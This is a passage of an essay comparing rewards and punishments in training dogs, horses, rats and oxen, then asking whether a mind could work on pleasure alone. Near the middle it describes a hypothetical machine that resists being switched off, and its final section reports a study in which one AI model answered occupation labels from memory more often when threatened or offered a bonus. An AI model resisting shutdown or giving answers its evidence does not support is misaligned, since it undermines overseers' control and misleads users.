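In the experiment, the collars were clearly faster and more reliable than food. The researchers dropped two dogs that needed more than the permitted 20 shocks, and the remaining six stopped running at the lure within two sessions. On the last day, with no shocks or food, all six left the lure alone in three tests on the same field. In a new field with a new lure, four of the six passed according to the paper's results, but its abstract gives a 67% failure rate. None of the 11 food-trained dogs passed any test.

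Three of the dogs that began with a stationary lure learned to turn back for food, but they ignored the word once the lure moved. Johnson and Wynne accept that more gradual training with food might work.

#### Was the food training a fair test?

Critics think the food groups never had a proper chance. Illis' *A critique of the “banana” shock collar study*, a strongly worded blog post, points out that nobody had taught these dogs to run 23 metres back to a trainer before asking them to do it in the middle of a chase. Reward-based trainers would normally start close by without distractions, then add distance and distractions one at a time. They would also keep the dog on a long line so that it couldn't ignore the call and keep chasing. In the experiment, a dog that ignored "banana" got to continue the chase, which it evidently liked more than the food.

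Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, also question the training protocols. DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, call the experiment the only published randomised controlled trial of its kind, but add that it was small, that the collar group got an extra session with the lure, and that nobody had checked how much the dogs wanted the food compared with other rewards such as toys.

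These are good objections to the claim that rewards can't stop a dog from chasing, but much weaker objections to the claim that the collars worked. Defenders of shock collars can also fairly answer that an owner whose dog chases cars may not have months to train it. Illis accepts that shocks would probably work faster on this task.

Studies that Johnson and Wynne review suggest that the effect can also last. New Zealand requires dogs to be trained before they enter areas where kiwi live, and trainers shock a dog when it touches a stuffed or frozen bird. In records of nearly 1,200 dogs, 89% needed only one shock in their first session. When researchers tested a different set of 55 dogs a year after training, only seven showed any interest in the birds. Records from later years showed that the aversion had weakened three years after training.

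When dogs are trained with shocks to avoid kiwi, the threat keeps working without further shocks, because a dog that avoids kiwi never learns that most of them don't give shocks. Rewarding dogs with food for ignoring kiwi would require someone to be in the forest to give the reward, at least until the habit was strong.

In another study, trainers tried to stop 42 police dogs from breaking away towards a decoy. An electronic collar worked for 39 dogs and a collar with metal prongs for 32. Only four dogs learned a signal that meant they would lose a reward, and the signal worked for three of them. Here, too, the trainers failed mostly in teaching the signal, so the study provides little evidence about how well the loss of a reward works for dogs that understand the signal.

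### How the dogs fare

The shocked dogs in Florida yelped, but Johnson and Wynne saw few other signs of stress. They measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the dogs' droppings and found no difference between groups. But only nine dogs provided a sample every day, and the researchers left out two of these, so they could easily have missed a real difference. The shocked dogs also spent more time staring at the lure they no longer chased, possibly out of frustration.

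Aversive training looks worse in larger studies. In *Does training method matter?*, Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) observed 92 pet dogs from seven schools around Porto, Portugal. Three schools used no unpleasant methods. At two others, unpleasant methods made up roughly a fifth to a third of what the trainers did, and at the remaining two, more than three-quarters. These methods included jerking the lead, shouting, slapping and shocks.

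| | Reward schools (42 dogs) | Mixed schools (22 dogs) | Aversive schools (28 dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip licks, a sign of stress, in 15 minutes | 4 | 18 | 56 |
| Cortisol at home (micrograms per decilitre of saliva) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Cortisol after class | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Trials needed to learn a bowl task | 24.8 | 29.6 | 28.7 |

The bowl task was part of a mood test. In an unfamiliar room, dogs learned that a bowl on one side always held sausage and a bowl on the other side never did. The researchers then put bowls between those two positions and timed how quickly each dog approached. A dog that expects good things should hurry to a bowl even when it is unsure whether the bowl holds food.

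Dogs from the aversive schools were slower than dogs from the reward schools to reach every bowl, including the one that always had sausage in it. Vieira de Castro and colleagues describe the slower dogs as more pessimistic, but they may just have been less eager or more wary of a strange room. The differences in learning speed are also uncertain, because no two groups differed reliably once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

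A second study gives better evidence about mood. *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods* compared 50 pairs of dogs matched for breed, sex, neutering and age. Dogs whose owners used two or more aversive methods were slower to approach the middle bowl and the one nearest the food side, where optimism should matter most.

In both studies, owners had chosen how to train their dogs. Someone with a difficult dog may turn to harsher methods, and a tense owner may make a dog tense in other ways. The Porto researchers excluded dogs with problems such as aggression and fearfulness, which should make the first explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Still, a difference of 56 lip licks to four during training is hard to attribute to the owners alone.

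The timing of punishment also affects how bad it is. In one experiment that Johnson and Wynne describe, laboratory beagles got strong shocks for going near simulated prey, for disobeying a call, or at random. Cortisol rose least in the dogs that could avoid shocks by staying away from the prey, and most in those shocked at random. Stalin's arbitrary arrests may have been similarly cruel because people had no reliable way to avoid them.

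Rewards can cause some distress too. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which some dogs got food every time they did the right thing and others got it only 60% of the time. Both groups learned equally fast, but the dogs with the less reliable reward were more pessimistic afterwards, even though nobody had hurt them.

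#### What the experts conclude

The American Veterinary Society of Animal Behavior's *Position Statement on Humane Dog Training* (2021) says there is no evidence that aversive methods are necessary. Undark's *Punishment, Puppies, and Science* (2022) reports a small study in which dogs trained with rewards seemed more playful and better at learning something new.

AVSAB's view fits the evidence on ordinary obedience well. It is less secure for chasing, because the Florida trial later gave at least some evidence against it. A lack of evidence that shocks are needed is also weaker support than evidence that rewards are enough.

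Trainers who use aversive methods disagree with the society but mostly practise something close to what it recommends. Of the 35 American trainers whom DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed, 18 used both rewards and punishments. They rated the two as equally effective but said they used rewards most often. Many kept punishment for aggression or danger.

### Horses and the release of pressure

A rider who wants a horse to move forward squeezes with her legs and stops squeezing when it walks. To slow it, she tightens the reins, which press a metal bit against its mouth, and loosens them when it slows. This is negative reinforcement, since the horse acts to end something unpleasant. With practice, the horse responds to a touch so light that a spectator may not see it.

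Riding relies on this method for practical reasons. The rider sits behind the horse's head, where the horse can't easily see her hands. She is already touching its sides and mouth, and she can start or stop the pressure within a fraction of a second while it moves. She would usually have to stop the horse to give it a carrot.

Trainers who brought the clicker to horses faced this problem. A clicker makes a sound that signals to an animal that it has earned food, so the trainer can mark the right moment and give the food a little later. According to an article quoted by Reducing Suffering, early clicker trainers copied methods for dolphins, which worked well for many tasks, but training a horse for riding was not quite the same. Unless they wanted to start again from nothing, they had to find ways to combine food with pressure.

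Trials with horses handled from the ground suggest that food can work as well as pressure. In 2011 Payana Hendriksen and colleagues reported on 12 horses that refused to enter a trailer. Some learned to walk in for food, and others to escape pressure. Ten of the 12 succeeded within 15 sessions, one fell ill and one failed. The horses that worked for food showed fewer signs of discomfort and needed about nine minutes per session, compared with eleven for the others.

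In 2008, Louise Innes and Sebastian McBride taught 16 rescued ponies to walk on a lead, stand for grooming, cross obstacles and enter a trailer. Ponies that learned with food were keener to take part than the others and tried out more behaviours in new situations. Carol Sankey and colleagues taught ponies to walk backwards on a spoken command. Five months later, those that had learned with food still sought out people more than the others did.

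In a trial with 34 horses that had to walk over a tarpaulin, Camie Heleski and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding food to pressure. All these trials were small, and none tested horses ridden at a gallop across a field.

Horse racing gives a better test of whether pain adds effort when an animal is already working hard. In 2020 Kirrilly Thompson and colleagues compared 67 British races in which jockeys could not whip horses to make them run faster with 59 similar races in which they could. Finishing times and the number of incidents did not differ. Fenoaltea's theory would suggest that pain gets more effort out of horses, which should have made the races with whipping faster. However, a horse that was whipped in earlier races may still run partly to avoid the whip, just as orchard pickers may work for months after one beating. Racehorses have also been bred for speed for centuries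 and may have had little effort left to give.

### Animals with jobs

The trials so far mostly concern lessons, which end when the animal has learned something, whereas a job goes on for years. Some animals do spend years doing useful work for rewards.

#### Rats that find landmines

APOPO, a charity based in Tanzania, trains African giant pouched rats to find landmines by smell. The rats are too light to set the mines off. When a rat scratches the ground above the target, a trainer clicks and gives it a bit of food. Rats must pass a blind test before they work on a real minefield.

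In 2011 Alan Poling and colleagues reported that rats in Mozambique had searched 93,400 square metres, about 13 football pitches, and found 41 mines and 54 other explosive devices. People with metal detectors then checked the same ground and found no more. The rats raised about one false alarm for every 300 square metres.

The work is careful, dangerous to get wrong and hard to check, so according to both theories about the task, reward should suit it better than punishment. A trainer could hardly punish a rat for missing a mine, because he wouldn't know the mine was there. But he also can't reward a find on the spot, because he doesn't yet know whether the rat is right, and a rat that never gets food for scratching will eventually stop.

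In 2014, Amanda Mahoney, Poling and colleagues tested a way to keep five rats searching for mines without rewarding them for finding real ones. They touched small bags of explosive to the ground, removed them, and gave the rats food for finding those spots. The rats kept finding real mines accurately, though they got nothing for it during the test. An employer who can't judge most of the work can therefore still use rewards, by mixing in some tasks with known answers and rewarding correct answers to those.

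#### Dogs that guide, search and pull

Handlers usually reward police and customs dogs with food or a ball game for searching. They choose dogs that are obsessed with toys, and the search becomes part of the game. How well the dogs search depends on the smell, the conditions and the handler.

A reward for reporting something also gives a reason to report it when it isn't there. In 2011 Lisa Lit and colleagues asked 18 dogs and their handlers to search rooms in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers had been told to expect some, and they reported 225 finds. Some of these mistakes were probably the handlers' own, while others may have come from dogs responding to their handlers' expectations. Either way, they resemble the false reports in the labour camps, although nobody in the study went hungry.

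Guide dogs have to be especially consistent, because a mistake can put their owner in front of a car. Schools used to rely heavily on praise and jerks of the lead, but many have since replaced much of the jerking with food. They also drop many of the dogs they breed for the job, often a third to a half. The dogs that graduate usually work for years, but schools have selected them for being calm and willing.

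Not all trainers of working dogs have made this change. *Comparing undesirable behaviours between 'designer' Poodle-cross dogs and their purebred progenitor breeds* suggests that gundog training in Britain kept its punishments longer than pet training did. A 1952 manual taught trainers to use precise physical punishment, and owners of cocker spaniels and Labradors are still more likely than owners of poodles and their crosses to mix rewards with aversive methods. The tradition may have lasted because it works, or only because trainers learn from other trainers.

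Sled dogs don't seem to need food or blows to start pulling. Before a run, the dogs often bark and throw themselves against their harnesses, so the driver has to hold the sled back with an anchor. In the Iditarod, a race of about 1,000 miles across Alaska, the fastest teams cover more than 100 miles a day for over a week. The driver stands at the back and steers the lead dogs by voice.

Sled dogs are the best animal example of work that is its own reward. But drivers breed from the keenest dogs and don't keep those that won't pull, and sled-dog kennels have a history of killing unwanted dogs. A dog's pleasure in running also doesn't show that it enjoys the eighth day of a race as much as the first.

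#### Oxen at the plough

Draught animals have done far more of the world's work than all of these combined. An ox can pull with a force of about a tenth of its weight for several hours a day. Its driver usually guides it with his voice and a stick, and the ox learns to keep walking to avoid the stick. Horses, donkeys and buffalo work in much the same way.

Ploughing is close to the kind of work Fenoaltea thinks pain suits best, since it takes great effort and a driver walking behind can see at once when the animal stops. But good field trials comparing the stick with food are hard to find, so the long use of sticks shows mainly that they are cheap and work well enough. A well-trained ox may seldom feel the stick, in which case it works mostly from habit and partly because of the threat.

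### From animals to labour in general

#### Hunger

Experimenters have traditionally kept laboratory rats at about 80% to 85% of the weight they would reach with free access to food, because a well-fed rat soon stops pressing a lever for pellets. The experimenter calls the pellet positive reinforcement, but he also caused the hunger it relieves. This resembles the "bonus bread" at Norilsk, where managers cut the ration and then let prisoners earn it back.

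A food-deprived rat doesn't work for reward alone under either of the baselines set out at the start. It would have been better fed if the experimenter had left the dish full, and a pellet may only bring it closer to feeling neutral.

But hunger isn't always necessary. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave rats a dish of free pellets alongside a lever that also produced them, and many kept pressing the lever for part of their food. Other researchers have since seen this in several species. Search dogs will chase a ball even when they haven't been deprived of one, and many pet dogs will sit for a treat after a full dinner. These animals probably work less than hungry ones would, but some of their work is clearly motivated by getting something they want.

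How strongly a reward motivates an animal depends on what the animal is used to. In *Magnitude of reward in selective learning*, some animals always got a small amount of food, some always got a large amount, and some got both at different times. The last group ran more slowly for the small amount than animals that always got the small amount, and faster for the large amount than animals that always got the large amount. A bonus may therefore motivate people best when they have recently had less, which would give an employer a reason to keep ordinary pay low.

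#### Stopping and starting

Punishment did best in the trials where dogs had to stop doing something, but most labour requires a worker to do something, often all day. In *A discrimination based on punishment* (Dinsmoor, 1952), food got rats to work, and shocks could only reduce how much they did. Twelve rats first learned to press a lever for food. Dinsmoor then shocked them for every press during alternate five-minute periods, and they pressed less in those periods than in the safe ones.

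So the success of collars in stopping chasing is better evidence about safety rules than about output. A painful warning might keep factory workers' hands out of a machine, but it wouldn't make anyone run the machine. Someone who uses pain to produce work has to threaten it for doing anything else, as a rider does when she squeezes until the horse moves. That takes closer supervision, because a frightened animal can also freeze, bolt or bite. In a review, Church (1963) concluded that an unpleasant stimulus can suppress a response under some conditions and make it more likely under others.

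Work with horses and oxen shows that pressure can get sustained, useful work out of an animal. But the research contains no clear example of pain producing more work than a good reward would have.

#### Choosing the willing

Animal trainers can also leave out animals that don't suit the job. Guide-dog schools drop nervous dogs, and sled drivers breed from eager ones. Even in the Florida trial, 11 of the 30 dogs were sent home because they weren't interested enough in the lure.

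A school can reject half the dogs it trains and still supply guide dogs, but a society can't rely on finding enough people who enjoy cleaning sewers. Some of the same sorting happens when people apply for the jobs they prefer. Workers who dislike their jobs would need enough pay to make up for it.

#### What people can do that animals can't

In some ways, rewards should work better for people than for animals. A trainer usually has to reward a dog within a second or two, or give a signal that food is coming, whereas a person will work all month for wages paid at the end of it. An employer can also explain what he wants instead of waiting for the worker to do it by accident, and he can promise a pension for thirty years' work.

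People can imagine distant punishments as easily as distant rewards, so an employer can also make effective threats about a more distant future than a trainer can. A clerk who has never lost a job can worry for years about losing one, but a dog can't worry about a shock it has never felt. Animal experiments can show how a blow or a meal affects behaviour, but they are likely to miss much of the fear people feel when they are told about a possible punishment.

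## Whether a mind could run on reward alone

Eager sled dogs and salaried workers can still feel pain and fear, so watching them work can't show whether a mind could do without unpleasant feelings altogether, as David Pearce proposed. To answer that, we have to ask how someone would design such a mind and look at the few people who come close to having one.

### Schubert's robot

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert described the main difficulty in his notes on Marvin Minsky's book *The Emotion Machine*, and Tomasik quotes these notes in his essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Schubert imagines a robot that learns only from pleasant feelings. The robot will sometimes injure its leg and have to look after it until it heals. A designer might make the robot enjoy looking after the leg, but then it has a reason to injure itself.

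Something like this happens to people. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) mentions people who become addicted to the endorphins (the body's own painkillers) released when they harm themselves.

The designer could reward the robot for escaping injury instead, but it would then look for danger to escape from. She could make it happier the safer it feels, but Schubert asks what would then stop it from neglecting an injury it got by accident. Her last option is to make all the robot's feelings more pleasant while keeping them in the same order, so that even the worst is mildly pleasant. Schubert replies that if this doesn't change the robot's behaviour, an injured robot will still yell for help as if it were suffering, and it is then hard to see how the pain has gone.

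Schubert thought the problem might be solvable, though not easily, and the part about injuries does seem to be. Suppose a robot gets 20 points an hour for picking apples on sound legs, 16 for resting a damaged leg, and 14 for picking on a damaged leg. It has no reason to jump off its ladder, because resting a damaged leg earns less than picking on sound ones. If it falls, it earns more by resting than by continuing to pick. Schubert's robots sought injury and danger because their designer rewarded treatment or escape without making the injury or danger lower their reward.

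Moving all the feelings up is a harder problem. A robot that got 0, −4 and −6 points would make the same choices as the one that got 20, 16 and 14. If the points were feelings, one robot would always be happy and the other would never feel better than neutral, but nobody could tell them apart by watching.

### Adding the same number to every reward

Tomasik shows why this holds in general. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train computer programs, a program tries actions, gets a number after each one, and learns to make the total as large as possible. Programmers call the number a "reward" even when it is negative.

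Suppose the program runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and gets the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T. If a programmer adds the same constant c to each of them, the total becomes

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + Tc

Adding a constant c to the reward at each of T steps raises the total by Tc whatever the program does, so the best plan stays the best. For example, suppose one plan scores −4 over ten steps and another scores −7. Adding 5 to every step changes the totals to 46 and 43, and the first plan is still ahead by 3. The result also holds if the program gives less weight to later rewards.

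In most cases, the sign of a reward makes no difference to behaviour, and programmers choose whichever is convenient. One simulated mouse got 1 for reaching its goal, −1 for hitting a wall and −0.1 for any other move. A program that balanced a pole got 0 until the pole fell, and then −1. The sign can matter in rare cases, such as when a roboticist smiles whenever the robot's screen shows a positive number and the robot's camera detects the smile.

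Computers store a punishment of −4 and a reward of 16 as different patterns of bits, and there is no reason to think that only one of them hurts. Tomasik thinks that even today's simple learning programs deserve a tiny amount of moral concern, but he finds it absurd that a minus sign could make the difference between happiness and suffering. He also suggests that researchers who worry about such programs should train them with rewards instead of punishments, though by his own argument changing the signs might achieve nothing.

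Tomasik is a functionalist about feelings, so he thinks what a feeling is depends on what it does in the mind. On this view, the two apple-picking robots feel the same, if they feel anything. Someone who rejects functionalism can say the robots' feelings differ, but then has to explain how anyone could find out.

Functionalists can still think that a mind could do the same work with less suffering, so long as something else about the mind changes too. Tomasik's example is a teacher who wants his pupils to do well in mathematics. He can make the lessons fun or threaten to fail lazy pupils. The pupils may get similar marks either way, but much of what goes on in their heads will be different.

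### When the worker can finish early

Tomasik's result depends on the program running for a fixed time. Suppose instead that a program can finish a job in 3 steps or in 10, and gets no reward or punishment afterwards.

| What the program gets | Total if it takes 3 steps | Total if it takes 10 steps | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each step | −3 | −10 | Hurries |
| +1 for each step | 3 | 10 | Dawdles |
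| 10 on finishing, worth a tenth less with each step of delay | 7.29 | 3.49 | Hurries |

Adding 2 points to the reward for each step makes a program that used to hurry slow down, because it now collects more points the longer the job lasts. A gardener on an hourly wage has the same reason to work slowly. This could suggest that workers hurry only if the work is unpleasant enough that they want to escape it.

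But the program with a single reward also finishes quickly, and it never gets a negative number. A reward of 10 points is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 after three steps and 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49 after ten. A builder who gets a fixed price on completion has a similar reason to finish soon, even if he likes building.

Pleasant work can still weaken this reason. If the program also gets 2 points for each step it spends on the job, with the same discount for delay, finishing in three steps is worth about 12.2 and finishing in ten about 15.2, so it will dawdle again. This happens only because the 2 points stop when the job does. If they continued afterwards, they would add the same amount to every plan, and the program would hurry to get its payment. So a contented worker has no reason to drag out a job if she expects to be just as contented at home, but an emulation whose owner will delete it when it finishes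 does have a reason, however much it enjoys the work.

A designer can get injured robots to rest and slow programs to hurry without using negative rewards. But whether such workers would feel good depends on where the hedonic zero lies.

### What fixes the hedonic zero

One possible test is whether someone would rather have an experience than no experience at all. If a program could switch itself off and counted being off as zero reward, it would do so at once if all its future rewards were negative and run for as long as it could if they were all positive.

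Tomasik doubts that wanting to keep existing is what separates pleasure from pain. He could still tell them apart if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and a simple program has no concept of death. The test also fails for minds that care about something other than their own feelings. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he imagines a machine whose only goal is for the universe to contain as few paperclips as possible. Its score can never rise above zero, but it would resist being switched off because there would be more paperclips without it.

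A more promising view may be that we seek pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. A man with a bad headache is glad when it becomes mild. On a good day he might well put on some music, but he wouldn't give himself a mild headache. However, people often seek one thing and avoid another in the same act. Someone who goes to the kitchen is both looking for food and getting away from hunger.

#### Separate systems for pleasure and pain

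Brains may provide a less arbitrary zero. If one system handles pleasure and another handles pain, the zero could be the point where neither is active.

Cells that release dopamine fire faster when things go better than expected and slower when they go worse. But they fire slowly to begin with and their rate can't fall below zero, so they have little room to slow down. In 2002 Nathaniel Daw, Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed that serotonin signals bad outcomes, and that the overall signal is dopamine minus serotonin. Later experiments have complicated this, since some serotonin cells also respond to rewards. The particular chemicals may not matter much, since in crickets dopamine seems to signal punishment and a different chemical signals reward.

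Brain damage provides more direct evidence that the systems are separate. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* describes patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex who still feel pain but say it no longer bothers them. Stimulating this area in rats made them avoid places where nothing had hurt them, while suppressing it stopped them from avoiding places where something did hurt them. Pleasure seems to depend on other areas. Damage to one of them, the ventral pallidum, can leave people and animals unable to enjoy anything.

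If this is right, a designer could in principle build a mind with a pleasure system and no pain system. This mind would work differently inside from one that feels pain, even if the two often behaved alike. Schubert's argument that the pain would remain applies to a mind in which only the numbers have changed.

Shriver's evidence also raises a problem for running a mind on pleasure. He argues that people who are suffering always want it to stop, but that pleasure and desire can each occur without the other. In one experiment, people chose solutions containing small amounts of morphine over salt water, though they reported no extra pleasure from them. Rats with damage to their motivational system still made the faces rats make when they enjoy sugar, but no longer tried to get it. Rats given amphetamines frantically pressed a lever for sugar pellets, but didn't seem to enjoy them any more than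 usual.

A designer who made bookkeeping pleasant might also have to make the bookkeeper want to do it. A bookkeeper who only wanted to work, without enjoying it or dreading anything, might get through a lot of accounts, but her work wouldn't make her feel better. Shriver accepts that later research could overturn his view. A rat's facial expressions are also only indirect evidence of what the rat feels.

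#### Why ordinary moments feel neutral

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that emotions require energy, so bodies use them sparingly. It takes less energy to make fire painful than to make everything except fire pleasant.

Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, applies this to nerve cells. Suppose an animal's day has ten moments: one pleasure of strength 3, two pains of strength 3, and seven uneventful moments. If a single group of cells signals pleasure by firing faster and pain by firing slower, it has to fire at a rate of 3 during the uneventful moments so that it can slow down when pain comes. Its firing over the day adds up to 27. If one group signals pleasure and another signals pain, both can stay silent during the uneventful moments, and the total is 9.

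Hunger doesn't fit the pattern very well, because it can make almost everything except eating unpleasant. But if Ng is broadly right, an animal that felt good all day would waste energy, so we shouldn't expect to find one. His argument matters less for digital minds, because a computer usually takes as much memory to store a 0 as to store a 5. The argument explains why evolution hasn't produced Pearce's gradients of bliss, but doesn't rule out engineers producing them.

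#### Being satisfied

Tomasik also suggests that pleasure might be the feeling that things are going well enough, and pain the feeling that something has to change. Someone enjoying breakfast keeps eating and doesn't wish that anything were different. A patient having his teeth cleaned also keeps doing what he is doing, but he is suppressing an urge to change things, since he would end the discomfort at once if he could do so without harming his teeth. Someone playing a tense video game may be sweating and still not want it to stop.

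On this account, a carpenter can try hard to improve a joint and be happy throughout, as long as she doesn't wish she were doing something else. The account also suggests a limit to Pearce's proposal. When the redesigned picker's feelings fall from 20 to 15, the fall has to make him correct his mistake. He may stay happy if a mild preference for 20 is enough to make him move his ladder. But if his sleeve is on fire, he probably needs an urgent wish to put it out, which on this account would make the experience unpleasant, whatever number the designer gave it.

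### Whether every craving is a discomfort

Some people think that even a mild preference of this kind is a slight discomfort. The Center for Reducing Suffering defends a related view, that no pleasure is better than perfect contentment. Buddhists have long held, similarly, that anyone who craves a change is already suffering.

On this view, the man who puts on music is removing a small discomfort rather than adding a pleasure. We could score a severe headache as −6, a mild one as −2, no headache as −1 and listening to music as 0. These scores fit his choices, but Reducing Suffering points out that 1,042, 1,046, 1,047 and 1,048 would fit them equally well, and then even the severe headache would be a pleasure. Since adding a constant to every score doesn't affect his choices, they can't show which scoring is right.

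Defenders of the view therefore rely partly on introspection. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has experienced many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is anything positive. It adds that several traditions of careful introspection have reached similar conclusions. This is some evidence, since these people have practised observing their own minds. But most people seem to regard severe pain as bad and intense pleasure as good, not just as less bad. Shriver also argues that pleasure can't simply be the absence of pain, because the two depend on different parts of the brain. This is a good reply to the claim that they are the same brain process at different strengths, but a weaker reply to the claim that the brain's pleasure system works by relieving cravings.

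Even if every craving is a discomfort, and gradients of bliss are therefore impossible, working because you want a coffee at eleven would still be much better than working because you fear the foreman. An employer who replaced all of his orchard workers' fear with mild cravings would have done nearly everything Pearce could reasonably ask.

### Whether the bliss would wear off

People get used to comfort, and then small annoyances start to bother them. After a year of feeling between 15 and 20, the redesigned picker might find 15 miserable. Some people go further and say nobody can feel joy without pain to compare it with.

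Reducing Suffering argues that no law of nature requires equal amounts of joy and suffering. Its thought experiment describes a mind that has unpleasant memories and feels as though its life has just become much better. If someone reset the mind to that point every few seconds, its life would keep seeming to improve and never get worse. The memories may still have to be unpleasant, but the bad experiences need not have happened.

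Brains do adapt, for example by reducing the number of dopamine receptors when people take stimulants. But Shulman and Bostrom thought designers could loosen this limit in digital minds, and even in humans adaptation is incomplete. Trauma can make people more sensitive to later frights rather than less, and some people are cheerful for most of their lives. These cheerful people, and people who feel no pain, are the closest thing we have to a test of Pearce's proposal.

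### People who feel little or no pain

In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues reported on six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain, though they could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All of them had injured their lips or tongues by biting them when they were very young, and most had broken bones or bone infections that nobody noticed until later. The researchers had first heard of the condition in the area through a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances. Like Schubert's robot, he had something to gain from hurting himself and no pain to deter him. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof.

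The surgeon Paul Brand tried to replace pain with a gentler warning. Many of his leprosy patients had lost the feeling in their hands and feet and kept injuring them. His team made gloves and socks with sensors that set off a light or a sound when the pressure became dangerous. Patients ignored these warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, but patients switched the system off before doing anything that would trigger it. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt, and that the patient must not be able to turn it off.

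This is probably the best evidence that a worker needs some unpleasant feelings to stay safe. But Brand was adding an alarm to minds that had evolved to rely on pain. His patients lost nothing at the time by ignoring a beep, whereas the apple-picking robot loses points for every hour it works on a damaged leg. A designer could build a mind that cares about warnings, which Brand couldn't do.

Reflexes can also protect an animal without suffering. Your hand leaves a hot stove before you feel the burn. But the animal needs something more to stay away from the stove next time. According to Shriver, rats with damage to the anterior cingulate still pull away from painful things normally, but no longer seem to want to avoid them.

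People born unable to feel pain can still be frightened, bored or ashamed, so their lives show what happens when only one unpleasant feeling is missing. They also lack the information pain provides. Some adults with the condition make up for this by checking their skin for wounds every day, and hold ordinary jobs.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, comes closer to Pearce's idea because she feels little pain or anxiety. Abdella Habib and colleagues described her case in 2019. At 66, she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is usually very painful afterwards. One of her hips had worn out without hurting. She had cuts and burns throughout her life, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She scored zero on questionnaires about anxiety and depression, and said she hadn't panicked in a recent car accident.

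The researchers found two genetic changes that seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a chemical in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. This may also be why she often forgets words and loses her keys.

Cameron worked as a teacher and brought up two children, so it is possible to do demanding work for decades with very little pain or anxiety. However, she is only one person, and someone whose genes made her more reckless might not have lived long enough for doctors to study her. Questionnaires of this kind usually ask about the past two weeks, so a score of zero doesn't mean she has never felt sad or irritated.

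### People who are nearly always cheerful

In 2002 Ed Diener and Martin Seligman studied 222 university students and compared the happiest tenth with the rest. The happiest students felt good most of the time, but they were seldom ecstatic and had occasional bad moods, so none of them stayed above the hedonic zero all the time.

Cheerful people can do useful work. In another study published that year, Diener and colleagues found that students who had described themselves as more cheerful when they started college in 1976 tended to earn more almost twenty years later. But in 2007 Shigehiro Oishi, Diener and Richard Lucas reported that people who gave their lives the highest possible rating tended to have lower incomes and less education than people who were slightly less satisfied, although the most satisfied people did better in close relationships. A little dissatisfaction may push people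 to earn more. Very happy people may also see less reason to work late.

Tomasik points out that depressed people behave differently from happy ones, so a person's usual mood is not like a constant added to a program's rewards. This helps Pearce's case against Schubert, who was discussing a change in feeling that made no difference to behaviour. A happier person does act differently, but she can still hold down a job.

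In mania, a very good mood can lead people to spend their savings or start a dozen projects and finish none of them. Part of the trouble seems to be that every plan feels wonderful, including the bad ones. A designer who wanted a worker to be both happy and useful would have to improve the worst feelings more than the best ones, while leaving enough of a gap between them to motivate the worker.

None of these people shows that a mind can work without any unpleasant feelings. Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, guesses that a functioning civilisation will always need some systems that respond to bad news much as animals respond to pain, but that such a civilisation could have far less suffering than ours. The human evidence fits his guess, but it is weaker evidence about minds nobody has built yet, because a designer could change things that are fixed in humans.

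### Threats and offers in prompts

Some users of AI language models threaten them or offer them money in the hope of better answers. Controlled tests of this measure what the models write, not whether they feel anything. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight kinds of puzzle. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and 68.1% when told there was no payment. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told each of seven models that winning a writing competition would bring about an outcome it had ranked highly, such as saving certain lives. This didn't improve the writing, but urging the models to do well usually did. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, asked three models to label people's occupations using only a short text. When the text gave no clue, one model answered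 from memory for 17.0% of famous names. This rose to 25.7% when the prompt threatened to remove inaccurate annotators, and to 29.3% when it offered a bonus for specific answers. The threat and the bonus had little effect on the other two models.
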